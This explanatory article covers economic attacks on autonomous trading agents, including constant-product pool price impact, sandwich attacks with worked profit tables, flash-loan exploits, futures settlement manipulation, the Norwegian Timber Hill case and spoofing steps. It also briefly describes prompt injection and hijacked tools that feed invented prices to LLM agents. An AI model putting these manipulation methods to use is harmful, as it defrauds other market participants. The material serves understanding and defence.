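# Economic attacks on autonomous trading agents

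## What is an economic attack on a trading agent?

A trading agent is software that decides on trades and places them without a human approving each one. Some agents follow fixed rules, some use a trained statistical model, and the newest use a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. An economic attack causes an agent to lose money by changing the market conditions it reads or trades against. The attacker can do this just by buying, selling, and placing or cancelling orders, without breaking into the agent or sending it instructions.

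An agent might buy any crypto token whose price has risen 3% within a minute, on the theory that such rises usually continue. Someone who already holds a rarely traded token can buy a little more to push the price up 3%, then sell to the agent when its order arrives. The software has worked as intended, but its owner has overpaid for the token. People fall for this too, but a fixed rule reacts the same way every time, so an outsider who watches the agent's trades for long enough can learn what triggers a purchase.

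### The agent's loop

Trading agents of every kind repeat four steps: they read the market, decide what to do, trade, and hold the resulting position. For example, the American brokerage Robinhood (2026) plans a feature called Loops that will let a customer have an agent check the market every morning and trade when certain conditions hold. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) describes how ElizaOS, an open-source framework for building crypto agents, splits the cycle into parts. "Providers" give a language model wallet balances, price feeds and past conversation. The model picks an "action", such as swapping one token for another, and "evaluators" then update the agent's memory.

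An attacker can act at any of three points where market conditions affect a trading agent: when it reads the market, when it trades, and while it holds a position. The agent reads the market as a few numbers, which may be the last traded price, the orders waiting on an exchange, the amounts of two assets in a pool, a value supplied by another program, or other people's recent trades. When it trades, the price it gets depends on which orders are there when its own arrives. While it holds a position, an agent that has borrowed to buy can lose everything it put up if the price moves against it, even if it never places another order.

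### The numbers an agent reads

Stock exchanges and the larger crypto exchanges run an order book, a list of waiting offers to buy and sell, with prices and sizes. Suppose the lowest offers to sell a stock are 100 shares at $10.02 and 300 at $10.05. Someone who wants 300 shares at once buys 100 at $10.02 and 200 at $10.05, paying an average of $10.04 a share. The lowest remaining offer is now $10.05, and the rise from $10.02 is the trade's price impact. The impact is small because the book has plenty of liquidity, meaning that a buyer can trade a lot near the current price. If the next offer after the first 100 shares had been at $14, the same order would have raised the last traded price to $14.

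Many waiting orders belong to market makers, traders that continuously offer both to buy and to sell. A market maker that placed the $9.98 bid and the $10.02 offer earns $4 if 100 shares trade on each side. It loses money if the price moves against it after only one side has traded, so a market-making agent keeps adjusting its bids and offers as the order book changes.

Many blockchain exchanges use an automated market maker instead of an order book. An automated market maker is a pool of two assets that sets its price by a formula from the amounts it holds. *Price is Only the Symptom* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that in the most common version, the product of the two amounts stays constant. If a pool holds 100 tokens and $10,000, its price is $100 a token. A buyer who removes 10 tokens must leave the pool with 90 tokens and $11,111, so that the product is again one million,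 and therefore pays $1,111. That is an average of $111 a token, and the pool's new price is about $123. The gap between the initial $100 price and the $111 paid is called slippage. An agent can set a slippage limit, which is the worst price it will accept. With a 5% limit, it would have paid at most $1,050 for the 10 tokens, so this trade would not have gone through.

A program on a blockchain cannot look up an outside price, so it relies on an oracle, a service or another program that supplies one. A lending program, for example, may use that price to limit a borrower's debt to 80% of the collateral's value. Suppose a borrower deposits 10 tokens when the oracle reports $100 per token, which sets the limit at $800, and borrows $700. If the oracle later reports $85, the limit drops to $680 and the position is open to forced liquidation, even though the borrower has done nothing. Anyone may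 then repay debt on the borrower's behalf and take collateral at a discount.

### Telling it apart from other attacks

An attack on a trading agent is economic if the agent followed its own rule and the market data behind its decision was real. A price is real if someone had traded at it. An order in a book is real if anyone could have traded against it while it stood, even if whoever placed it meant to cancel it.

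Stealing an agent's keys is not an economic attack, because the thief then does the trading and the agent's rule plays no part. Prompt injection is not one either, because the agent carries out instructions that an attacker has hidden in text a language model reads, such as a news item or a token's name, instead of its owner's instructions. A fabricated data feed is also excluded, because the agent follows its rule but the data is false. *TradeTrap* (2025), a study of attacks on agents built on language models, includes an attack in which a hijacked tool sits between the agent and its price source and supplies invented prices at which nobody ever traded.

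A false news story is harder to classify. *TradeTrap* also covers planted stories of crises and breakthroughs, with prices left untouched. An agent whose rule is to react to news has followed its rule, and the prices it read were true, but the text misled it. In *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026), planted text determined which way the agent traded, but the undisturbed market determined whether the trade lost money. An economic attacker moves the market itself and so has much more control over the victim's loss.

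Economic attacks are hardest to distinguish from exploits of software bugs. On February 16, 2026, an attacker took money from a pool that traded a token named XDK. According to Wu and colleagues' reconstruction, the token's code removed XDK from the pool whenever someone sold, without removing the matching share of the other asset. The attacker used a flash loan (a blockchain loan without collateral that the borrower must repay within the same transaction) to buy XDK, then triggered the faulty function repeatedly. As the amount of XDK in the pool shrank, its price soared, and the attacker sold. The attacker did trade at that price, but faulty bookkeeping had produced it, so this was a bug rather than an economic attack.

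Wu and colleagues use a broader term, economic-state manipulation, which covers both XDK and ordinary price pushing. Their measure of harm is useful here too. It is the gap between what happened and what the same operation would have produced without the interference. A comparison like this is necessary because agents often lose money in undisturbed markets. Even with it, attacks can be hard to distinguish from aggressive trading, as *Clockwork Finance* (2021) points out, because many attacks on blockchain programs exploit an inefficiency for profit, and so does legitimate arbitrage (buying an asset where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive).

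In *SoK: Decentralized Finance (DeFi)*, a survey of finance on blockchains, Werner and colleagues (2021) reserve the word "economic" for attacks that take time and can fail. If an attacker can push a pool's price, exploit a program that reads it, and reverse the push within one transaction, they class the attack as technical, since a failed attempt costs only the fee. Pushing a price averaged over a longer period counts as economic, because other traders can step in while the attacker's money is at risk. The distinction matters a good deal for what an attack costs, but less for the victim. In both cases the program read a true pool price and followed its rule, so both meet the two-part test. Werner and colleagues also distinguish manipulating a price that an oracle then reports correctly, which meets the test, from corrupting the oracle itself, which does not.

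A broader map comes from Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce*, who sort the threats to language-model agents that handle money into five categories:

- agent integrity: prompt injection, poisoned models, compromised tools and tampered memory
- transaction authorization: the custody of keys, spending limits, and whether the payment matches what the agent meant to do
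- inter-agent trust: false identities, collusion and manipulated negotiations
- market manipulation
- regulatory compliance: money laundering, audit trails and liability

Market manipulation only partly overlaps with economic attacks. It includes sandwich attacks, in which someone buys just before a victim's purchase and sells just after it, so that the victim pays a higher price. But it also includes agents that manipulate markets for their owners, and fake news meant to trigger many agents at once. Mao and colleagues trace 12 ways a failure in one layer of a trading-agent system can cause harm in another. In one, subtle manipulation of a price feed gradually builds up a bad position. If the attacker moves the price through real trades, they don't need to break into any system.

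Their definition of an autonomous financial agent excludes bots that follow fixed rules. The exclusion makes sense for prompt injection, which only works on a system that interprets text. But an economic attack requires only that its target react predictably to the market, and a bot that follows fixed rules is at least as predictable as a language model.

### True prices from thin markets

A price can come from a real trade and still be almost useless as a measure of an asset's value. During a crypto crash on October 10, 2025, the token ATOM reportedly fell below $0.01 on Binance, the largest crypto exchange, and then returned to about $3.50. The Block's *Binance pays $283 million in compensation following Friday's depegs, covering user losses* (2025) reports the exchange's explanation that there were no other buyers left, so sell orders were matched with purchase offers that customers had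 left open for years, some since 2019. An agent that valued its ATOM at the last price during the drop would have read the data correctly and written its holding down to almost nothing.

In a costlier case the same evening, USDe, a token meant to be worth $1, fell below $0.66 on Binance while its price elsewhere barely moved. According to The Defiant's *Is Binance to Blame?*, Binance valued customers' collateral at its own exchange's prices, so the drop triggered forced liquidations. Binance paid holders of USDe and two other tokens about $283 million in compensation. Bloomberg Government's *Binance Raises Compensation for Customers Liquidated in Selloff* (2025) reported that the exchange had acknowledged "technical issues" and would hand out another $300 million.

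There were rumours that this was an attack. Binance played them down, pointing out that prices across the market had reached their lowest point by 21:21 UTC, while USDe lost its dollar peg only after 21:36. That timing is good evidence that the fall in USDe did not cause the crash, but it does not settle whether someone deliberately pushed USDe down once the market was already weak.

Werner and colleagues describe an earlier episode, from November 2020, which they class as incidental. Dai, another dollar token, traded at $1.30 on the exchange Coinbase Pro for about 20 minutes. An oracle that relied partly on Coinbase passed a price of $1.23 to Compound, a lending program, where people who had borrowed Dai now appeared to owe 23% more than before. This triggered liquidations of about $89 million of collateral, and the borrowers lost that 23% plus a 5% liquidation discount on the assets affected.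 In the survey's terms, a program that acts on an estimate of an outside fact fails when its rule gives a different answer for the estimate than it would for the fact.

All of these episodes pass the two-part test or come close, so passing it does not prove an attack. The test rules out intrusion and false data. An attack also requires that someone moved the market on purpose to profit from the reaction, and price records alone are seldom enough to establish that.

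### In what sense the victim is rational

Werner and colleagues use a weak standard of rationality from game theory, under which a rational agent never plays a strictly dominated strategy, meaning one that does worse than some alternative whatever everyone else does. Buying into a rising market meets this standard because the purchase is profitable if the rise is genuine. Victims of economic attacks can also meet a stricter standard by choosing the action with the highest expected profit given what they observe. The error is in the market model they use to calculate that expected profit.

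Suppose a price has jumped from $100 to $103. In the agent's records, 60% of such jumps carried on to $106 and 40% fell back to $100. Buying at $103 then earns 0.6 × $3 − 0.4 × $3 = $0.60 on average, so the agent buys. Now suppose that an attacker manufactures a share *q* of the jumps and lets the price fall back every time. The average profit becomes

(1 − *q*) × $0.60 − *q* × $3 = $0.60 − $3.60*q*,

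which turns negative once *q* exceeds one sixth. Records from before the attacker arrived give no warning of this. Nor is *q* a fixed property of the market that better records would pin down. The attacker will manufacture more jumps for as long as the agent's reaction makes them profitable, so the agent's own rule changes the odds on which the rule depends.

An agent that ignored every jump would be safe from this attack but would give up an average of 60 cents on each natural jump. An owner who has never encountered an attacker may reasonably prefer an agent that responds to jumps.

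### Which agents are exposed today

On September 29, 2026, Robinhood announced trading agents inside its ordinary app. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reported that roughly 29 million customers would get access. By comparison, more than 150,000 customers have opened accounts for their own agents since May, when Robinhood began letting customers connect them. Roberts says agents are "transacting" nearly 30 million times a day, but Robinhood counts uses of its tools, which presumably include looking up a price. In the new app, the customer approves each trade unless they switch that setting off. While the setting is on, a person still makes the final decision, and Mao and colleagues would class the software as a co-pilot.

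Other brokers and crypto firms, including eToro, Public and Coinbase, also let customers connect agents. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) names RockAlpha and Composer as further examples of language-model agents that already manage real money.

Many crypto projects that advertise an AI agent do not have one that trades. Yu and colleagues, whose affiliations include the crypto investment firm Pantera Capital, surveyed more than 1,900 projects and examined 10 closely. Three traded pooled funds actively, two used passive strategies, and five gave advice or ran simulations. Even where the wallets were public, the researchers could not verify whether software or a person had started a given trade. The sums were also modest. The flagship agent built on ElizaOS managed about $139,000 at the end of November 2025.

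Fixed-rule programs on blockchains have a much longer record of losses. Wu and colleagues collected 276 attacks from October 2020 to March 2026, with total losses of $524 million, though their count includes cases, like XDK, in which faulty code caused the losses. Prediction markets, where people trade contracts on future events, have grown quickly. On Polymarket, daily trading in contracts on whether a cryptocurrency's price will rise or fall over the next few minutes or hours grew from a few million dollars in October 2025 to roughly $30–40 million by March 2026, according to *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026). These figures include trades by people as well as bots.

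## What does it cost to move a price, and when does it pay?

Whether any of these agents is worth attacking comes down to a sum. Someone who wants to push a price up has to buy, and then has to get rid of what they bought. Their profit is

(proceeds of selling − cost of buying) + gain on any side position − fees.

A side position is a separate holding, such as a futures contract, whose payout depends on the pushed price. The victim can add to the attacker's gains in two ways. An agent that buys at the raised price pushes it higher still, so the attacker sells for more. An agent on the losing side of the contract pays out more when it settles. The attack loses money unless these gains exceed the cost of moving the price and undoing the move. The same holds in reverse for an attacker who sells first to push a price down.

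### Why buying and selling back usually loses

In *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, Kyle (1985) explained why buying moves a price at all. His model has one insider who knows what an asset is worth, "noise traders" who buy and sell at random, and competing market makers who see only the total of everyone's orders. A large net purchase may mean that the insider has good news, so the market makers raise the price. In equilibrium the rise is proportional to the net order:

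*p* = *p*₀ + *λ*(*x* + *u*),

where *p*₀ is the starting price, *x* the insider's order, *u* the noise traders' total and *λ* the price rise per share. Kyle calls 1/*λ* the depth of the market, the number of shares it takes to move the price by $1. He finds that *λ* equals half the market makers' uncertainty about the asset's value divided by the typical size of the noise traders' orders (both measured as standard deviations). If ordinary trading halves, a given order moves the price twice as far.

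The market makers cannot tell a manipulator from an insider, so anyone who buys enough can raise the price, but selling the shares lowers it again. Suppose *λ* is $0.001 and the price is $100. Someone who buys 1,000 shares in one order raises the price to $101 and pays that for every share. Selling them in one order brings the price back to $100, so they receive $100 a share and lose $1,000. Splitting the purchase and the sale into ten orders of 100 shares each cuts the loss to $100, because each purchase now costs only ten cents a share more than the matching sale brings in. Smaller orders reduce the loss further but never turn it into a profit.

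Huberman and Stanzl (2004), in *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage*, worked out which kinds of price impact rule out price manipulation, which they define as a round trip (a series of purchases and sales that add up to zero) with a positive expected profit. They separate the temporary part of a trade's impact, which affects only that trade, from the permanent part, which carries over to later ones. They prove that if the permanent part follows the same rule at all times, manipulation is ruled out only if that part is proportional to the size of the trade and equal for purchases and sales.

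Suppose that buying ten shares in one order raises the price by $2, while selling a single share lowers it by ten cents. A trader buys ten blocks of ten, taking the price from $100 to $120 and paying $111 per share on average. The trader then sells the 100 shares one at a time, which lowers the price to $110. The average sale price is $114.95, so the trader makes a profit of $395.

In real markets, purchases and sales may not move prices equally. Huberman and Stanzl cite some studies in which large purchases moved prices more than large sales, and others that found the opposite. If those estimates are right, anyone could make money by trading back and forth. Huberman and Stanzl think it at least as likely that the studies used the wrong model, either by assuming that price impact stays the same over time or by confusing its temporary and permanent parts.

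Price impact that changes over time matters most for attacks. In an example from the same paper, an asset starts at $10 and each unit bought raises the price by $1, until the third period, when the market becomes so liquid that trades no longer move the price. A trader buys one unit at $11 and another at $12 while the market is illiquid, then sells both at $12 once it is liquid, earning $1. An attacker usually cannot wait for the market to become liquid by chance, but an agent that will buy at the raised price provides the liquidity.

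### The cost in a pool

An automated market maker lets us compute these costs exactly. For a pool holding *x* of one asset and *y* of another, the constant-product rule is *x* · *y* = *k*, and the price of the first asset, in units of the second, is *y*/*x*. In a pool with 1,000 ETH (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain) and 2,000,000 USDC (a token meant to be worth $1), *k* is two billion and ETH costs 2,000 USDC.

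To double the price without changing the product, a buyer has to multiply the pool's USDC by √2 and divide its ETH by √2. That leaves 2,828,427 USDC and 707.1 ETH in the pool. The buyer pays 828,427 USDC for 292.9 ETH, an average of about 2,828 USDC per ETH.

If the buyer sells the ETH straight back, the pool moves back along the same curve and returns the full 828,427 USDC. This is the limit of the slicing in Kyle's market, since the pool in effect charges a new price for every tiny fraction of a coin. Only fees stand in the way. Heimbach and Wattenhofer (2022), in *Eliminating Sandwich Attacks with the Help of Game Theory*, give the formula that Uniswap, the best-known exchange of this kind, uses with a fee *f* on whatever a trader puts in. Someone who pays in *a* USDC receives

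*x*(1 − *f*)*a* / (*y* + (1 − *f*)*a*) ETH.

At Uniswap's 0.3%, spending 828,427 USDC and selling the ETH straight back loses about 3,500 USDC.

The push becomes much more expensive if other traders react before the attacker has sold. As long as ETH trades at 2,000 USDC elsewhere, arbitrageurs can buy it there and sell it to the pool until the pool's price is back at 2,000. The attacker then holds 292.9 ETH worth 585,786 USDC but paid 828,427 for it. Before fees, the attacker has lost about 242,600 USDC to the arbitrageurs.

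For a push that multiplies the price by *r*, the same calculation gives a loss of *y*(√*r* + 1/√*r* − 2). The loss is proportional to the size of the pool, and it grows steeply with the size of the push:

| Price rise in the pool | USDC spent | Loss if others restore the price |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1% | 9,975 | 50 |
| 10% | 97,618 | 4,543 |
| 100% | 828,427 | 242,641 |
| 300% | 2,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

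*An analysis of Uniswap markets* (2019) derives the cost this way for a pool alongside an outside market so deep that trades there don't move the price, and notes that the result is a minimum once fees are included. *Cost of Manipulation in AMM-Based Oracles* (2026) likewise defines the cost as the smallest loss, valued at undisturbed prices, that an attacker can take to shift an oracle's reading by a given factor. Doubling the price therefore requires 828,427 USDC of capital, but the attacker's cost can range from the fees alone to slightly more than 242,641 USDC, depending on who trades next.

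### Adding a victim: the sandwich attack

Now suppose that a trading agent with no slippage limit sends an order to spend 100,000 USDC on ETH. On Ethereum, such an order normally waits in a public queue, the mempool, until whoever assembles the next block of transactions includes it. Bots scan the queue. An attacker who spots the order can sandwich it between a purchase and a sale. With a push that doubles the price, or very nearly does once there are fees, the three trades go as follows:

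| Step | No fees | 0.3% fees |
|---|---:|---:|
| Attacker spends | 828,427 USDC | 828,427 USDC |
| Attacker receives | 292.89 ETH | 292.27 ETH |
| Agent spends | 100,000 USDC | 100,000 USDC |
| Agent receives | 24.15 ETH | 24.10 ETH |
| Agent would have received without the attack | 47.62 ETH | 47.48 ETH |
| Attacker sells the ETH for | 878,940 USDC | 875,185 USDC |
| Attacker's profit (rounded) | 50,510 USDC | 46,760 USDC |

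Without fees, the attack costs the agent 23.5 ETH, worth about 46,900 USDC at the undisturbed price. The remaining 3,600 USDC or so of the attacker's profit comes at the expense of arbitrageurs. Without the attack, the agent's purchase would have raised the pool's price to 2,205 USDC, and arbitrageurs would have profited by bringing it back to 2,000.

Fees make small orders unattractive to attack, because the attacker pays them on the full amount used to move the price, however little the victim spends. According to *The Potential of Self-Regulation for Front-Running Prevention on Decentralized Exchanges* (Heimbach, Schertenleib and Wattenhofer, 2023), a sandwich can be profitable only if the victim's order exceeds *f* · *y*/(1 − *f*)², where *f* is the pool's fee rate and *y* is its reserve of the asset that the victim pays with. In this pool, the threshold is 6,036 USDC if the attacker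 barely moves the price. If the attacker doubles the price, the agent must spend about 7,100 USDC for the attacker to break even.

Without fees or a slippage limit, the attacker's profit grows the further they push the price, approaching the agent's entire 100,000 USDC. Heimbach and Wattenhofer show that with fees, there is a most profitable attack size, because the attacker pays the fees twice. In practice, attackers usually reach the victim's slippage limit before that size, so they push the price exactly as far as the limit allows. If the agent in the example accepted at most 1% less ETH than it expected, the attacker could spend only about 10,300 USDC on the push and would earn roughly 1,050 USDC before fees.

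### Getting out before anyone else

The attacker makes the 50,510 USDC only by being the first to sell after the agent buys. If an arbitrageur sells first and returns the pool's price to 2,000, the attacker loses 242,641 USDC, the same loss as with no victim. The arbitrageur collects that sum plus the agent's overpayment, about 294,300 USDC in total. Ignoring fees, the attacker therefore needs to succeed at least 83% of the time to break even.

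On Ethereum, an attacker can use services such as Flashbots to submit all three transactions as a bundle in a fixed order. Heimbach and Wattenhofer describe such attacks as "virtually risk-free" and cite a count of more than 84,000 sandwiched transactions on Uniswap in April 2021. A later revision of the paper by Heimbach and colleagues reports more than 130,000 on Ethereum's exchanges in August 2024.

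The attacker no longer risks others trading before it can exit, but it must compete for a place in the block. Any bot can detect the agent's order and calculate the same profit. Before bundles became common, bots competed for early positions by offering higher fees. An attacker who expects to earn 46,760 USDC can afford to offer nearly all of it to whoever orders the transactions, and may have to if a rival does. The agent loses the same amount however they split the money.

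Thin liquidity affects the success rate an attacker needs to break even more than it affects the profit from a successful attack. In a pool a tenth of the size, with 100 ETH and 200,000 USDC, doubling the price would take 82,843 USDC, and the same 100,000 USDC order from the agent would earn the attacker about 54,700 USDC before fees. If arbitrageurs traded first, the attacker would lose 24,264 USDC. An attacker without any guarantee about the order of trades would therefore break even with a success rate of 31%, compared with 83% in the larger pool. This matters especially on order-book exchanges, where an attacker can't reserve the next trade.

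### Flash loans

Against some victims, the attacker can borrow the capital through a flash loan. The lender needs no collateral because the blockchain cancels the whole transaction if the borrower hasn't repaid by the end of it. An attacker with almost no money can borrow 828,427 USDC, buy enough ETH to double the pool's price, get the victim to trade, sell the ETH and repay the loan, all in one transaction. Nobody else's trade can come in the middle of a transaction, so arbitrageurs can't restore the price before the attacker sells. The attacker still pays the pool's fees and any fee the lender charges.

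An attacker can use a flash loan to move the price against a victim only if the victim trades inside the attacker's transaction. Flash loans therefore suit attacks on programs that trade whenever an outsider calls them, but not on ordinary agents that send their own orders when they choose. In a sandwich attack, the agent's order is a separate transaction, so a loan taken out for the attacker's first trade would fall due before the agent had bought anything.

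xToken, a crypto project, ran such a program in May 2021. Tong and Murray, in *TradFi, Meet DeFi*, describe how an attacker used a flash loan to acquire a large amount of a token called SNX and sold it into a Uniswap pool, crashing its price there. The attacker then deposited money with xToken. Its program followed its rule and swapped the deposit through that same pool, then issued far too many of its own tokens in return. The attacker sold these in a different pool, where the price was still normal, and repaid the loans. Tong and Murray put the damage at $24 million. The second pool mattered as much as the loan, because dumping the tokens into a market the attacker had just distorted would have given back much of the gain.

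An attacker can also profit from moving a price by taking out a loan they never intend to repay. In a case that the security firm BlockSec reconstructed, an attacker swapped 26,775 WBTC, a token that tracks Bitcoin, for USDT, another dollar token. The swap raised the value that a lending program assigned to the attacker's collateral. The attacker borrowed 10.1 million of a third dollar token against it, more than the collateral was really worth, then reversed the swap and repaid the flash loan. This left the attacker with 99,976 USDT and 53.2 WBTC. In these cases, the amounts an attacker borrows and trades are a poor guide to the profit.

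### A larger bet on the side

Manipulators used side positions long before blockchains. A cash-settled futures contract pays the difference between an agreed price and the settlement price, which comes from trading in the underlying asset. In *Futures Manipulation with "Cash Settlement"*, Kumar and Seppi (1992) showed that a trader with no information about an asset can earn an expected profit by taking a futures position and then trading the asset to move the settlement price. The trader loses money buying the asset at a raised price but gains on the whole futures position. The intuition is that the manipulator comes out ahead if the futures position is larger than the amount of the asset bought, because cash settlement acts as "an infinitely liquid market" for closing the contracts (Kumar and Seppi, quoted in Agarwalla, Jacob and Varma, 2014, *High Frequency Manipulation at Futures Expiry*).

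This is the same pattern as in Huberman and Stanzl's three-period example. The manipulator pushes the price in a market where trades move it and exits through a contract where they don't.

Suppose a market-making agent has sold the attacker a contract that pays the rise in the pool's price on a given amount of ETH. The contract settles just after the push, and arbitrageurs then restore the price before the attacker can sell. Doubling the price pays 2,000 USDC per ETH in the contract, so a contract on 122 ETH, well under the 292.9 ETH bought, covers the loss of 242,641 USDC before fees. Kumar and Seppi's condition is more demanding because it protects even a manipulator who pays the final price on every unit from a loss, whereas the pool charges less for the first coins than for the last.

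An attacker with a smaller contract can profit from a smaller push. On a contract for 50 ETH, doubling the price would bring in 100,000 USDC but lose more than twice that in trading. Raising the price by 10% would bring in 10,000 USDC and cost 4,543. For small pushes, the gain grows in proportion to the push, while the trading loss grows roughly with its square. Without fees, some push would therefore be profitable for a side position of any size. Fees and the attacker's other expenses make the smallest positions unprofitable.

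Side positions can also be far larger than the market that settles them. Zhang (2021), in *Competition and Manipulation in Derivative Contract Markets*, compares a benchmark price for natural gas in Houston with the futures that depend on it. The benchmark is based on trades of about 1.4 million units of gas a week, while the outstanding futures cover more than 75 million units across many delivery months. A trader holding 2% of those futures has a position about as large as a full week of the trades that set the benchmark.

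### When the sum comes out negative

A large contract does not guarantee a profit. On September 27, 2012, when a set of Indian stock futures expired, one company's share price rose from 69 to 88 rupees in the last ten minutes of trading. The futures settled at the volume-weighted average price over the final half hour. India's securities regulator alleged that a group of connected traders had pushed the price, and that they held futures on 7.2 million shares, 76% of all outstanding futures on the stock.

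Agarwalla and colleagues calculated that the push raised the settlement price by about 7 rupees, but shares traded in the last three minutes cost about 14.5 rupees more than before. More shares also changed hands in those minutes than the group's futures covered, so if the group had bought them all from strangers, it would have lost about twice as much on them as it gained on the futures. According to the regulator, most of the trades were between members of the group, so most of the overpayment stayed within it. Trading with oneself to create a price is fraud, and it avoids the cost that normally protects a settlement price. When Agarwalla and colleagues wrote, the regulator had lifted its interim restrictions on the group but was still investigating.

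They also explain why such trading has to be fast. Given time, traders who would lose from a higher price, or who think the shares are overpriced, would sell, and the manipulator would have to buy from them. Trading programs that ignore price, by contrast, help a manipulator. An arbitrageur who needs to match the settlement price may have a program send equal orders every 30 seconds throughout the final half hour, whatever the price. If the program is buying, someone who already owns shares can push the price up and sell to it. If a futures contract makes up the difference for the program's owner, the loss falls on whoever is on the other side of that contract.

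Competition also reduces these profits. Kumar and Seppi find that manipulators' total gains fall to zero as their number grows, although their trading still affects the market's liquidity. In the model from *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, a market maker who expects manipulation treats a late purchase as weaker evidence of good news and moves its price by less. Manipulating every time would therefore make each purchase move the price less, so the manipulator does it only some of the time.

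They also favour nights and weekends. The same study flags the five-minute periods in which someone most likely pushed the price of Bitcoin to win a bet on Polymarket. Of these, 56% fell overnight and 44% at weekends, compared with 40% and 27% of normal periods. That fits Kyle's formula, in which a given order moves the price further when there is less ordinary trading. An agent that trades around the clock without reducing its order sizes in quiet hours is therefore placing full-sized orders when the price costs least to move.

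## How can an attacker exploit the way an agent reacts to orders?

From November 2007 to March 2008, two Norwegian day traders repeatedly bought shares from a market-making robot on the Oslo stock exchange and sold them back to it minutes later at a higher price. The robot belonged to Timber Hill, a firm specialising in automated trading. The traders did not know each other, but each had noticed, by watching orders and trades, that the robot moved its prices after every trade, however few shares had changed hands. *HR-2012-00919-A* (2012), the Norwegian Supreme Court's judgment in the criminal case against them, describes how they used this.

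The robot usually kept an order to buy and a higher-priced order to sell in the market all day. The traders first bought a fairly large block of shares at its normal selling price, and the robot raised both its prices. They then bought only a few of the shares it was offering at the new selling price, and it withdrew the rest and raised both prices again. The traders repeated these small purchases until the robot's buying price was well above what they had paid for the block. Then they sold everything back to it, in several trades if its order was too small to take all the shares at once. The robot lowered its prices after each sale, so the last shares sold for less than the first. The traders also did this in reverse, selling a block, pushing the price down with small sales and buying the shares back more cheaply.

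Prosecutors charged one trader with 42 counts of market manipulation and the other with 30, and the lower courts disagreed about whether their trading was a crime. Before brokers' fees, the traders gained NOK 243,000 and NOK 156,442, or between NOK 5,000 and NOK 6,000 a count. Some of the attempts lost money.

### Ten shares counted as much as a thousand

Suppose a robot offers to buy at 99 and to sell at 101, and raises both prices by 1 after each purchase, whatever its size. A trader buys 1,000 shares at 101, then five lots of 10 at 102, 103, 104, 105 and 106, for a total of 106,200. The robot now buys at 105, so the trader sells all 1,050 shares back to it for 110,250 and makes 4,050.

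Nearly all of that profit comes from the first block, which the trader sells for 4 more per share than it cost. The small lots cost 104 a share on average and sell for 105, so the trader makes 50 on them too.

Now suppose the robot raises its prices by 1 for every 1,000 shares bought. The first block raises the robot's buying price from 99 to 100, but the five small lots add only 0.05 in total. The trader pays about 106,100 for all the shares, sells them at 100.05 each and loses about 1,050. Buying more small lots would not help, because they now move the price only in proportion to their size.

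Timber Hill's robot broke Huberman and Stanzl's rule that price impact should be proportional to trade size. The traders could exploit this by pushing the price up with tiny trades and then selling in large ones.

A smaller buying order limits the damage. If the robot in the first example bought only 350 shares at a time and lowered its prices by 1 after each sale, the trader would sell at 105, 104 and 103 and make 3,000. If it bought only 105 shares at a time, the trader would need ten sales at an average price of 100.50 and would lose 675. A market maker that shows only small orders is harder to exploit this way, though it does less business with everyone else.

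Reacting to small trades can be sensible. According to the judgment, investors who want a lot of shares may place only small orders to avoid driving up the price. A market maker that ignored these orders would keep selling to such investors too cheaply. The mistake was to give a purchase of ten shares as much weight as a purchase of a thousand.

The traders also needed little interference from the rest of the market. All three shares they used were illiquid, so few other buyers and sellers could disturb the price they were building up. They usually had to finish within a few minutes, before someone else broke the pattern.

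Two court-appointed experts thought the traders had hardly misled anyone except the robot. Someone who really wanted the shares would have bought everything on offer at the lowest price before paying more. The traders usually bought less than that, so others had no reason to think the price was too low. But the exchange noticed the trades because they set off automatic alarms, and it halted trading in one of the shares on March 14, 2008. According to Norges Høyesterett, Timber Hill later ended its practice of moving prices after every trade regardless of size.

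### Orders placed to be cancelled

The Norwegian traders had to make a real purchase each time they moved the price. Spoofing is cheaper because the attacker places orders and cancels them before anyone trades against them. It works on agents that read the order book as well as past trades.

Suppose that other traders are offering to buy 500 shares at $9.98 and to sell 500 at $10.02. An agent has learned that prices tend to rise when waiting buy orders far outweigh waiting sell orders, so it buys whenever the ratio exceeds three to one. It sells in the opposite case. An attacker who holds 100 shares can exploit this in four steps:

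1. The attacker offers to sell the 100 shares at $10.01, which is now the lowest selling price in the book.
2. The attacker places an order to buy 2,000 shares at $9.97, just behind the best buying price. The book now shows 2,500 shares wanted and 600 for sale.
3. The agent sees a ratio of more than four to one and buys the attacker's 100 shares at $10.01.
4. The attacker cancels the order for 2,000.

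The attacker then does the reverse, offering to buy 100 shares at $9.99 and placing a large sell order at $10.03. The agent sells its shares back at $9.99. The attacker has earned $2 at the agent's expense, and nobody has traded against either of the large orders. An honest market maker would have had to wait for someone who wanted to trade.

Two dollars is very little, so a spoofer needs to repeat the trick many times or use larger amounts. In layering, a variant that Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang (2020) describe, the attacker places a relatively large number of orders on one side of the book. The attacker might split the 2,000 shares into five orders of 400 each, at one-cent steps from $9.97 down to $9.93. This also works on an agent that looks at several price levels, and no single order stands out.

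The large orders carry some risk. If someone sold 700 shares in the example before the attacker cancelled, the first 500 would go to the buyers at $9.98, and the attacker would buy the other 200 at $9.97 in a falling market. Spoofers therefore keep their large orders behind other people's and move them whenever the price moves. *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known prosecution, that of Navinder Singh Sarao. Sarao allegedly used a program to place about $200 million of orders that seemed to bet on a fall in the US market in 2010, and replaced or modified them 19,000 times before cancelling.

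Such orders are hard for an agent to recognise because cancelling is normal. Wang and colleagues cite a finding that traders cancel 95% of orders of this kind on the Nasdaq exchange, half of them within a second. An order is a spoof because of the intention behind it, which the order book does not show.

### When spoofing works

To measure the effect on traders that learn from the order book, Wang and colleagues built a simulated market with 28 or 65 traders and a single asset. Some of the traders ignored the book, apart from sometimes accepting a good price in it, and relied on their own noisy estimates of the asset's value. The others also learned from recent orders which prices were likely to be accepted. For a bid at price *P*, a learning trader estimated the chance of success as

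*A* / (*A* + *R*),

where *A* counts recent bids at *P* or lower that succeeded, plus recent offers to sell at *P* or lower, and *R* counts recent bids at *P* or higher that failed. It then chose the price with the highest expected gain, which is the chance of success multiplied by the difference between the asset's value to the trader and the price.

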